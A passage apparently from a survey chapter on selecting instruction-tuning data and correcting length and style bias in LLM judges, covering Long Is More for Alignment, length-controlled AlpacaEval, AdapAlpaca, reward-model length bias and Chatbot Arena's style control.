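Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tried a much cheaper rule, keeping the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. They compared these with the 1,000 Alpaca examples that had the highest GPT-3.5 scores (AlpaGasus-1k) and with LIMA, a hand-assembled dataset from 2023. LIMA's makers chose 750 questions and answers from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote another 250 themselves, and gave all the answers a uniform style. They believed that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pre-training and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it what style to answer in.

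When the base model was Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the 1,000 longest answers to all three rivals over 1,030 prompts. That model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3% against LIMA, its closest rival. Google's PaLM-2 also preferred it. The evaluation prompt came from AlpaGasus and included a request to rate the level of detail. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison at AlpaGasus's original size of 9,000 examples, and GPT-4 again preferred the model trained on the longest answers to the one trained on the highest-scoring answers.

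They also ran AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers. The win rates below are not corrected for length. The average answer length, in characters, is in brackets.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Alpaca | 2.74% (586) | 3.42% (450) | 3.90% (556) |
| AlpaGasus-1k | 2.69% (745) | 4.91% (502) | 4.87% (540) |
| LIMA | 2.74% (1,360) | 6.76% (1,197) | 5.64% (1,097) |
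| 1,000 longest | 3.16% (1,810) | 7.13% (937) | 4.80% (1,104) |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 6.00% (1,732) | 11.74% (1,170) | 8.44% (1,646) |

The first four figures for Llama-2-7B are too close together to rank. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 3%, the standard error is about 0.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest figures. All of these models lose to GPT-4 Turbo nearly every time, so the benchmark barely distinguishes them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 3.16% and 2.74% imply that the longest-answer model would win about 54% of direct comparisons with full Alpaca or LIMA. When it was compared directly with LIMA, it won 62% of the comparisons that were not ties.

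Some results favour the older method. On Mistral-7B, AlpaGasus-1k beat the full set by 1.5 points with answers only about 50 characters longer, and on Llama-2-13B it won by one point with slightly shorter answers. Neither lead is far outside the noise, but length can hardly explain them. LIMA beat the longest answers on Llama-2-13B, both here and in direct comparisons. AlpaGasus-1k scored 6.06 on MT-Bench with Mistral, while the longest answers scored 5.80.

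The results also depend on the pool. Evol-Instruct is a collection of 70,000 examples, made by having a language model rewrite Alpaca's instructions to be more complex. Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 3.44% when trained on the whole collection, 4.09% when trained on the 1,000 longest answers, and 4.32% when trained on the 1,000 examples with the best GPT-3.5 scores. The score-selected model also wrote much shorter answers than the longest-answer model (1,156 characters against 1,866). In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the longest-answer model still had a small advantage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Evol-Instruct has better answers than Alpaca, so selection by score finds good examples more easily.

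### The scorer and the evaluator wanted different things

GPT-3.5 gave most of the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers a score of 3.5, well below the AlpaGasus threshold, and the two selections barely overlap. The examples that Chen and colleagues published suggest that this is because a scorer can nearly always think of something to add to an essay, while a one-line fact can be perfectly accurate. GPT-3.5 gave full marks to "Good luck" as a translation of "Bonne chance", but gave a paragraph comparing commercial and investment banks 4.0 because it "could benefit from more detail".

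A bias inflates the measured gain only when the judge that selects the data and the judge that evaluates the model share it. If GPT-3.5 did not favor longer answers when it scored Alpaca for accuracy, or slightly favored shorter ones, then length bias could not explain much of AlpaGasus's advantage over random data in GPT-4's evaluation. Most of that advantage must have come from something else, such as the removal of wrong and empty answers, or from another preference that the two OpenAI models shared.

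In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shen (2024) compared each rule's selection with a random subset of the same size. The experiments used Llama-2-7B and three pools: Alpaca, WizardLM (another name for Evol-Instruct) and Dolly, a collection of 15,000 examples written by people. GPT-4 judged every pair of responses in both orders. The figures are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

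| Pool and subset size | Best ChatGPT scores vs random | Longest vs random | Longest vs best ChatGPT scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | +9.6 | +46.3 | +41.5 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 | +15.7 | +35.6 | +28.8 |
| WizardLM, 4,200 | +8.9 | +14.0 | +5.9 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | −2.2 | +28.1 | +28.5 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | +15.8 | +24.7 | +13.5 |

In the statistical model of judge bias, keeping the longest tenth of the data produced 60% of the judged gain from keeping the highest-scoring tenth. On Alpaca, selecting by length produced two to five times the judged gain from selecting by score. The model assumed that the scorer and the evaluator had the same preferences, but here they did not. An evaluator that rewards detail will favor data chosen for length over data chosen by a scorer that does not reward length, so the ranking of the two rules cannot by itself show which data is better.

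### The case against a length explanation

Zhao and colleagues anticipated the objection that GPT-4 simply likes long answers. They consider their evidence against it conclusive, though it comes from several tests of unequal strength.

The comparison with LIMA is some of the better evidence that answer length alone is not enough to win. On the 1,030 prompts, the LIMA model lost to the longest-answer model even though their answers were about equally long. With Mistral as the base model, the LIMA model wrote the longer answers but still scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval.

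Zhao and colleagues also forced the weaker models to write more. They blocked the marker that ends an answer until the model had written 150 tokens (word fragments), which brought the full-Alpaca and AlpaGasus-1k models up to the length of the longest-answer model. Both judges still clearly preferred the longest-answer model. But a model that has finished its answer and cannot stop will ramble or repeat itself, so the forced answers are probably worse than what the same model would have written freely. This biases the test in favour of the longest-answer model.

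Asking a model for a different length is more natural. On Mistral, the full-Alpaca model wrote answers of 197 tokens when asked for a certain number of paragraphs, against 184 for the longest-answer model. In a second comparison, AlpaGasus-1k wrote 143 tokens with the same kind of request, and the longest-answer model wrote 158 when told to use as few words as possible. Both judges preferred the longest-answer model in both comparisons. These results are the strongest evidence that the preference does not come from length alone, though they cover only one base model. None of the prompts tried on Llama-2-7B changed the length of its answers.

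Zhao and colleagues also raised the maximum length of an answer from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The average answer from their best Llama-2-7B model grew from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, while its win rate barely changed, from 7.88% to 7.83%. This is weak evidence about ordinary answers, because a higher limit can lengthen only answers that had already reached 2,048 tokens, well over a thousand words, and those had probably gone wrong before that point.

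The last row of the AlpacaEval table shows that when GPT-3.5 criticised and rewrote the 1,000 longest answers, the win rate on Llama-2-7B nearly doubled, while the model's own answers became slightly shorter. Something other than length clearly affects GPT-4's judgements. But the rewriting instructions included suggestions to adjust the level of detail, "add bullet points, or use comprehensive words". Bharadwaj and colleagues found that judges favour lists and elaborate vocabulary, among other features, so part of the improvement may come from another bias in the judge.

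On four tests with known answers (ARC, MMLU, TruthfulQA and Winogrande), the base model averaged 53.1%. Training on either AlpaGasus-1k or the 1,000 longest answers raised the average by about one point, and training on LIMA raised it to 55.9%. Selecting for length therefore did not lower the average, but the large advantage over AlpaGasus-1k that GPT-4 had found did not appear on these tests, and LIMA did better than the longest answers even though both judges had preferred the latter. Training on the rewritten answers raised the average to 56.4%. Nearly four fifths of that gain over the base model came from TruthfulQA, and the MMLU score hardly changed.

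Shen's benchmark results give more support to choosing long answers. On seven tests that don't require long answers, the model trained on the longest Alpaca answers averaged 49.9%, compared with 48.1% for the model trained on the examples ChatGPT scored highest, 47.9% for random examples, 46.2% for the full set and 47.4% for the base model. The largest difference was on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where training on random examples lowered the base model's score from 39.6% to 35.2% and training on the longest raised it to 41.3%. Long answers may help partly because they do less harm to abilities the model already had.

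### 425 human preferences

The evidence that people also prefer the longest-answer model comes from one study. Zhao and colleagues took 100 prompts from their test sets and collected 425 preferences between the Llama-2-7B model trained on the 1,000 longest answers and the one trained on all of Alpaca. The longest-answer model won 71.0% of these comparisons. Even if the votes on each prompt were perfectly correlated, leaving only 100 independent observations, the standard error would be about 4.5 points, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

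But full Alpaca was the weakest baseline available, and people had already preferred AlpaGasus to it in about two thirds of the prompts that did not end in a tie. Comparing 71% with two thirds means little because the two human studies used different base models, sizes and instructions. Neither study asked people to compare the longest answers with AlpaGasus, LIMA or a random subset. The evidence for the title claim, that a rule based on length beats careful selection, still comes only from language model judges.

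The comparison with full Alpaca also doesn't isolate the effect of data selection, because the models were trained differently. The full-data model was trained for three epochs, with each example cut off at 512 tokens. The models trained on 1,000 examples ran for 15 epochs, with a limit of 2,048 tokens and a different learning rate. Some of the 71% may be due to these differences.

The annotators had instructions to judge only relevance and helpfulness and to disregard length and an engaging tone. If they followed these instructions, the result is good evidence that the longer answers had better content, and it may understate how much people would otherwise prefer those answers, since many readers want detail. If fuller answers impressed them anyway, the result still partly reflects length. No second group of annotators worked without the instructions, so it is hard to know how much the instructions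 mattered.

The published examples help explain the preference. Asked for a five-day tour of Switzerland starting from Basel, the full-Alpaca model listed long drives between cities and sent the traveller to Bern and Interlaken twice. The longest-answer model gave each day its own activities, such as a cable car, a boat trip and a museum. It also recommended a "famous Meierihne cheese" that does not exist. Annotators will choose the second itinerary if they don't check whether the cheese exists, and probably even if they do.

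Shen also checked GPT-4's verdicts by reading 50 comparisons that the longest-answer model had won against full Alpaca. In 33 of them, both answers did what the instruction asked, GPT-4 chose the more detailed one, and Shen agreed that the details helped. In four, GPT-4 preferred a worse answer because it was more detailed. Shen takes this 8% error rate as a sign that the judge is reliable enough. But Shen was the only annotator, and the sample contained no comparisons that the longest-answer model had lost. The check shows that extra detail in these models' answers is often useful, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-4 is right overall.

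Shen also removed "level of details" from the evaluation prompt and told GPT-4 to ignore length. The verdicts stayed the same in 94% of cases, but this is no more reassuring than the similar check on AlpaGasus.

### Random selection from millions of examples

Alpaca is small, repetitive and full of errors, so almost any sensible selection rule has something to remove. Later work tested selection on larger and more varied pools, and most of the methods did badly. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) drew subsets of 10,000 examples from two pools: OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers used six selection methods that don't need an outside scorer, and drew five random subsets from each pool. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B and tested them on mathematics,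 reasoning, programming, knowledge and instruction-following, without an LLM judge. The paper appeared in the *Findings* of the EMNLP conference in November 2025.

No method was significantly better than random selection. The significance test is weak because it pools scores from tests of very different difficulty, but the averages lead to the same conclusion. Six methods, two models and two pools give 24 results. A method no better than random selection would beat the best of five random draws one time in six, or about four times in 24. Five of the results did so, all by less than a point, and ten fell below the worst random draw.

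Selection by length did better for one of the two models. Xia and colleagues grouped the examples by topic and took long ones from each group. Llama-3-8B then averaged 56.2% with OpenHermes and 55.5% with WildChat, about three and two points above the mean of the random subsets. Qwen2-7B gained nothing from OpenHermes and lost about half a point with WildChat. Bias in an LLM judge can't explain Llama's gains, so long examples sometimes teach a model more. Qwen2 is the stronger base model, and its lack of improvement suggests the benefit depends on what the model can already do.

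These results do not directly refute AlpaGasus, because Xia and colleagues left out methods that use an external scorer. Scoring a million examples with a commercial model would have cost too much. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did not use a ChatGPT filter either, but they included AlpacaEval among their seven tests, so an LLM judge's ratings can be compared with scores on tests that have known answers. They selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on them.

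One of their methods, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), keeps examples whose answers remain hard for a model to predict even after it has seen the question. The model trained on IFD's selection scored 44.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 29.0% for a random selection balanced across sources, but it averaged 34.3% on the six other tests, compared with 43.2%. Someone who looked only at the judge's scores would have missed this loss. Much of it came from SQuAD and TydiQA, reading tests on which the right answer is a short phrase, so the drop may reflect longer answers more than lost knowledge. The model also scored about three points lower on both mathematics and MMLU.

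Selection can still work at this scale. Ivison and colleagues' best method, RDS+, selects training examples that the base model represents internally in much the same way as sample questions from the target test. The resulting model scored 53.5% on AlpacaEval and averaged 50.0% on the other six, well above random selection on both. Unlike AlpaGasus, RDS+ requires knowing in advance what the model will be tested on.

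### Separating length from the rest

A random subset is a fair control only if it resembles the selected data in everything except the property of interest. In *MADS*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) select examples that together activate as many different patterns of a model's internal units as possible. Because this method tends to choose longer instructions, they compared it with a random set that had the same distribution of instruction lengths. Each set contained 15% of a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4. Llama-2-7B improved by 2.28% over training on the full pool when fine-tuned on the matched random set, and by 5.10% when fine-tuned on the MADS selection.

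On this measure, the control achieves a little under half of MADS's gain. But the percentages are averages of relative changes, which give great weight to tests with low scores. On HumanEval, for example, MADS rose from 15.6% to 18.1%, which is about four more problems out of 164 but counts as an improvement of nearly 16%. In plain points, the average over the six tests rose by 1.1 for the control, the matched random set, and by 1.4 for MADS, so the control achieves about four fifths of the gain. The control matches the length of the instructions but not of the answers, so it provides only limited evidence about the rule of taking the longest answers. The main comparison also has no ordinary random subset, so it is unclear how much of the control's gain comes from longer instructions and how much from training on less data. None of the six tests uses an LLM judge, so judge bias does not affect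 these figures.

Long answers may also have succeeded for a reason unrelated to judges or quality. A model learns mainly from the answer during fine-tuning, one token at a time, and 1,000 long answers contain far more tokens than 1,000 random ones. Zhao and colleagues held the number of examples constant and let the amount of text vary. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, did the reverse. They sorted two large instruction collections, Natural Instructions and FLAN, by each of four simple measures, cut each ranking into three parts with equal numbers of tokens, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on each part.

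The best predictor of learning was the length of the answer divided by the length of the prompt. In all four combinations of model and collection, training on the third of examples with the highest ratios gave the lowest perplexity on held-out examples, meaning that the model predicted their answers best. The total length of an example predicted learning poorly. In FLAN, 86% of the examples with the highest ratios were in the shortest third. A measure of how closely the answer's meaning matched the prompt also seemed useful, but much less so after Necula and colleagues removed the examples with the highest ratios. Removing the best-matched examples hardly affected the results for the ratio.

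Claude Sonnet 5 also scored the trained models' answers to 100 questions, with instructions not to reward length. The high-ratio models were near the top in every combination, but this is weak evidence because the scores overlapped so much and each model was trained only once. Even the "long" answers here were short, with a median in the highest third of 9 tokens in Natural Instructions and about 25 in FLAN, compared with 1 and 3 in the rest. The finding is mostly that a model learns more from answers that are a sentence long than from answers like "yes" or "positive", which differs from Zhao and colleagues' preference for essays over paragraphs.

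Judging by the medians, answers make up over a third of the text in the highest-ratio third of FLAN and under 3% in the rest, so even with equal totals, the high-ratio models had more than ten times as many answer tokens to learn from. A control with the same number of answer tokens in every part would show whether the high-ratio examples are better or whether the model just trained on more answer tokens.

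## Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Zhao and colleagues had to make rival models write more before they could argue that GPT-4 was not simply rewarding length. A statistical correction takes less work, because it needs only the lengths of the answers and the judge's existing verdicts. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues built one for the AlpacaEval leaderboard in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. It estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

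### Fitting the length effect and removing it

For each of the 805 prompts, the judge (a version of GPT-4 Turbo) gives a probability that the new model's answer is better than the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to these probabilities. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$, the predicted probability of a win is

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

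where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The model term is the new model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi_m$ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The function $\tanh$ is nearly linear for small differences and levels off at 1, so extra text on an already long answer adds little. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ measures how hard the prompt is for the baseline, which may be better at coding than at other tasks, and the $\psi$ values let this matter more for some models than for others.

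The second step sets the length term to zero, as if the two answers were equally long, and averages the result over all prompts:

$$\text{controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose that a model has a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.8, that its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and that the instruction term is zero. Since $\tanh(1)$ is 0.76, length adds 0.61 and the total is 0.21, which gives a raw win rate of 55%. Removing the length term leaves −0.4, which gives a controlled win rate of 40%. The correction therefore changes the result from slightly better than the baseline to clearly worse. Even longer answers would hardly help, because the length term can't exceed 0.8, which limits the raw win rate to 60%.

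Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each prompt using all 120-plus models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model does not change the scores of the old ones. The length-controlled score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping a model with the baseline turns a score of 40% into 60%.

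The method treats length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the judge partly through length, and removes that part of the effect. The result is correct only if that part is entirely bias.

### How well the correction works

To see how easily a model could raise its score by writing more, Dubois and colleagues told several models to answer in as much detail as possible, or to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information. Some of the resulting win rates, in per cent, were:

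| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview (November 2023) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

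GPT-4 Preview is also the baseline, so changing one sentence in the prompt moved its win rate against itself from 22.9% to 64.3%. After the correction, it moved only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Mixtral's score became almost insensitive to the instruction. The correction had less effect on Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, which still gained about 12 points between the concise and the detailed prompt. On the log-odds scale, which the regression uses, the correction removed 78% of GPT-4 Preview's movement but only 42% of theirs. Some of the remaining movement may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something the reader needed.

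The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07), so it is good but not decisive evidence. The 38 models range from very weak to the best of their time, so ranking them is easier than comparing the near-equal models in a curation study.

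Correcting for length gives developers a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut nearly all of them down to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate fell to 3.7%, but a plain regression attributed the losses to the answers' shortness and estimated a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. To limit this, the published version includes a weak penalty on $\phi_m$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first. The altered answers then scored 12.2%, still more than three times their raw rate. A simpler method, which calculates separate win rates for longer and shorter answers and averages them, did far worse, adding 40.8 points to the raw rate. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena was also lower, at 0.95.

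### Why open models lost places

The baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters. Most commercial models gave shorter answers, so they gained from the correction. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, saw its win rate rise from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places. Among the leading models, those that lost ground were open models with longer answers than the baseline's. Snorkel's version of Mistral, trained by DPO with a small ranking model called PairRM, averaged 2,616 characters. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it dropped eight places, as did two other models tuned with PairRM.

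Dubois and colleagues note that the biggest losses in rank were among open models that had gone through RLHF, and that AlpacaEval was a likely optimization target for such models. They call the pattern consistent with the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's length bias. They are right to be cautious, because preference training often lengthens answers even when nobody is aiming at a leaderboard, so the pattern does not show intent. Still, part of these models' raw scores came from length. For Snorkel's model it was the smaller part, as the model kept 30 of its 35 points.

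### When a longer answer contains more

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges favour longer answers mainly because they contain more information. They split an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", measured by the entropy of the answer given the question. They assume that the two add up, but some of their experiments are informative without that assumption. Pasting GPT-4's answer three times in a row tripled its length, but its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, while those that covered all the relevant aspects of a question won. So GPT-4 wasn't rewarding length alone, at least in these tests. Other judges may, since Soumik found that Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured padding that added no facts.

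Hu and colleagues' alternative to the regression, AdapAlpaca, changes the baseline's answers instead. They had GPT-4 Preview answer every AlpacaEval prompt at five lengths, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and compared each model's answer with the reference in the same range. They also had 25 researchers and technology professionals judge the pairs, both with the original baseline and with the matched one. Win rates for two of the three models, in per cent, were:

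| Model and instruction | People, original lengths | Judge, original lengths | Judge, controlled by regression | People, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4, detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
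| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1 | 50.8 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed, relevant and logical | 53.5 | 56.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 50.9 |

When people compared answers at their original lengths, their preferences were much closer to the judge's raw verdicts than to the length-controlled ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled win rate is seriously misaligned with human preference. This comparison is not quite fair, because the regression estimates a preference between answers of equal length, while these people saw answers of unequal length. Their votes do show that readers valued the detail that the regression discards.

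A fairer standard is the human win rate at matched lengths. The regression's estimate differs from it by about eight points on average over all nine combinations of model and instruction. It overestimates the win rate of concise answers and mostly underestimates that of elaborate ones. Coarse matching may explain some of this gap. The shortest references average 146 words, so a 40-word answer is still compared with a much longer one. The two methods also measure different things. The regression estimates how the model would do if it wrote as much as the baseline, though a weak model may have nothing to add in a longer answer. AdapAlpaca instead makes the baseline write about as much as the model.

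The judge's verdicts on matched pairs were always within about one point of the human ones. This is closer than expected, because if GPT-4 and the human majority disagreed on 30% of 805 prompts, chance alone would produce differences of about two points. The result would be more convincing with a second group of annotators.

Hu and colleagues also ran the reference answers through AlpacaEval, which shows how the regression treats one model at five lengths. The baseline's own answers average 364 words.

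| Average words | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The length-controlled win rate is fairly stable up to about 700 words and then drops by 18 points, although the raw win rate hardly changes. This is probably because almost all of the longest answers are much longer than the baseline's, so the regression has few pairs of similar length to learn from and has to extrapolate. Selection rules such as keeping the longest examples can produce the kind of model for which the controlled rate is least reliable.

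AdapAlpaca also gives a direct estimate of how much of a training gain remains after controlling for length. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO, which lengthened the average answer from about 200 words to about 275. At 7 billion parameters, the win rate rose by 4.7 points against the original baseline and 3.2 against the length-matched one. The gains were 6.5 and 5.1 points at 13 billion, and 8.3 and 7.0 at 70 billion. Measured in percentage points, then, 68% to 84% of the gain remained. But the matched references are easier to beat, which raises the starting win rate, and near the bottom of the scale a one-point gain from a higher starting rate is a smaller improvement. Measured in log-odds, 53% to 67% remained. On either measure, most of the gain was not due to length, but a considerable part was.

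### One length effect for all prompts

AlpacaEval's regression gives each model a single length coefficient for all 805 prompts, whether the user wants a travel itinerary or a one-word answer. The judge gives only one verdict per model and prompt, which is too little data to estimate a separate coefficient for each prompt. The single coefficient is also uncertain, and the controlled score depends on it. In the worked example, a raw win rate of 55% becomes 40% with a coefficient of 0.8 and 46% with a coefficient of 0.5. That six-point difference is larger than many published gains from data curation.

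*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correction to a reward model can work on average and still fail within single prompts. For example, a factual question might have answers of 50 to 150 words that all score about 1, and an essay question might have answers of 450 to 550 words that all score about 3. Length makes no difference within either question. If a developer pools the answers, though, 400 extra words appear to be worth two points, and the obvious correction is to subtract half a point per 100 words. This removes the pooled relation between length and score but creates a bias within each question, where the shortest answer now scores about half a point more than the longest.

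Fein and colleagues observed something similar in practice. They had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and scored them with five reward models. An existing correction that works on pooled data reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but within single prompts it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. After the correction, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers, up from one. Picking the best of 64 answers, as developers often do to build training data, depends entirely on comparisons within a prompt.

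The same happened with school mathematics, where the answers are known. With the pooled correction, the reward models' top choice was right 61.2% of the time on average, compared with 62.1% without correction. Fein and colleagues' own method finds the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones and removes it. Removing it raised accuracy to 62.8%, but nearly all of the improvement came from the oldest and weakest of the five models.

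Fein and colleagues say that length-controlled AlpacaEval has a similar limitation because it also learns its adjustment across examples. They did not test this directly, and the analogy is only partly right. AlpacaEval's regression uses the difference in length between two answers to the same prompt and has a separate term for the prompt's difficulty, so it would avoid the mistake in the example above. But it still assumes that extra length has the same effect on every prompt. If a selected dataset makes a model write longer answers only where detail is useful, the correction will remove part of a deserved gain. Fein and colleagues also report length-controlled win rates as one measure of their method's success, which suggests that they find the metric usable for comparing whole systems.

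Tests by Fein and colleagues show that developers can go too far in removing length bias from reward models. They paired a wrong solution to a mathematics problem with a correct one of similar length, and then with a wordier version of the correct one. A reward model from 2023 scored the correct solution higher 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was wordy. Four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, did worse when the correct solution was wordy. The Allen Institute's model fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, and three from Skywork fell by between 7 and 14 percentage points. The test is extreme, since the wordy versions were nearly three times as long as the originals, but a reward model that picks a wrong answer because the right one is wordy is biased against length.

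### Controlling for formatting as well

Chatbot Arena's operators corrected for length and formatting together in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which applies the same kind of regression to human votes. LMSYS is the research group that then ran the site. It added four features to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the chatbots: the length of the answer and the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

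$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}$$

where $\beta$ is a model's strength, $f_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ in an answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so 20 words against 40 counts for much more than 500 against 520. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, this one estimates a single length effect for all models together.

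Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. Between two equally strong models, one unit of the length feature would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent appeal of lists was really the appeal of long answers. (What these voters like, and what happens to models that developers train on their votes, is a matter for the section on human evaluation.)

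The effect on individual models was considerable:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling length | Controlling formatting | Controlling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, while controlling for formatting alone moved it up eight, even though length affects the votes more overall. A model that uses unusually little or unusually much formatting can therefore keep most of the resulting disadvantage or advantage after a length correction. The same presumably holds for AlpacaEval, where the judge is GPT-4 rather than a human voter.

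LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational. If a model writes out its reasoning, its answer becomes longer and more likely to be correct, and the regression may attribute the whole improvement to length. The group planned randomised trials to settle such cases.

Style control has since spread to LLM judges. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, publishes a style-controlled leaderboard for Arena-Hard, where the regression adjusts a judge's verdicts instead of people's votes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and emotional tone to the features used to adjust the votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load.

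As of 2026, Arena (formerly LMArena) does not apply the same controls to all its rankings. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 it returned its leaderboard for search models to the plain Bradley–Terry ranking, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it began to count votes from a new kind of comparison, in which the site turns an ongoing chat into a contest between two models. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns had an advantage. Arena added a term to the regression to correct for each bias, but it could do so only after its staff had found them. Similarly, a controlled metric protects developers only against the features that someone thought to include.

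### What a selection method shows by winning under length control

If a model trained on selected data has a higher length-controlled win rate than one trained on a random subset of the same size, the judge prefers its answers by more than the fitted length effect can explain. This is useful evidence against the suspicion that the selection rule merely found long examples and the judge rewarded long answers. The evidence is strongest when the two models write answers of about equal length, because the result then hardly depends on the regression. If the selected data makes the answers much longer, a developer would do better to compare answers that are actually similar in length, as Hu and colleagues did.

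The length-controlled win rate still reflects the judge's other preferences and depends heavily on which model is the judge. When Dubois and colleagues repeated the evaluation with other judges, the order of five models stayed the same, but the controlled win rate of the June 2023 GPT-4 was 30.2% with GPT-4 Preview as judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. The baseline answers came from the judge itself in some cases and from a rival model in others, so the effects of judge and baseline are hard to separate here.

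A gain that disappears under length control doesn't prove that the selected examples only taught the model to pad its answers. A test with known answers can at least show whether the longer answers are correct more often.

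## SOS-Bench: judged gains set against tests with known answers

A length-controlled win rate still reflects a judge's opinion, and by 2024 many developers published little other evidence. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) lists 19 papers on training methods and datasets. Eight of them relied only on LLM judges in their main text, including seven of the ten from 2024.

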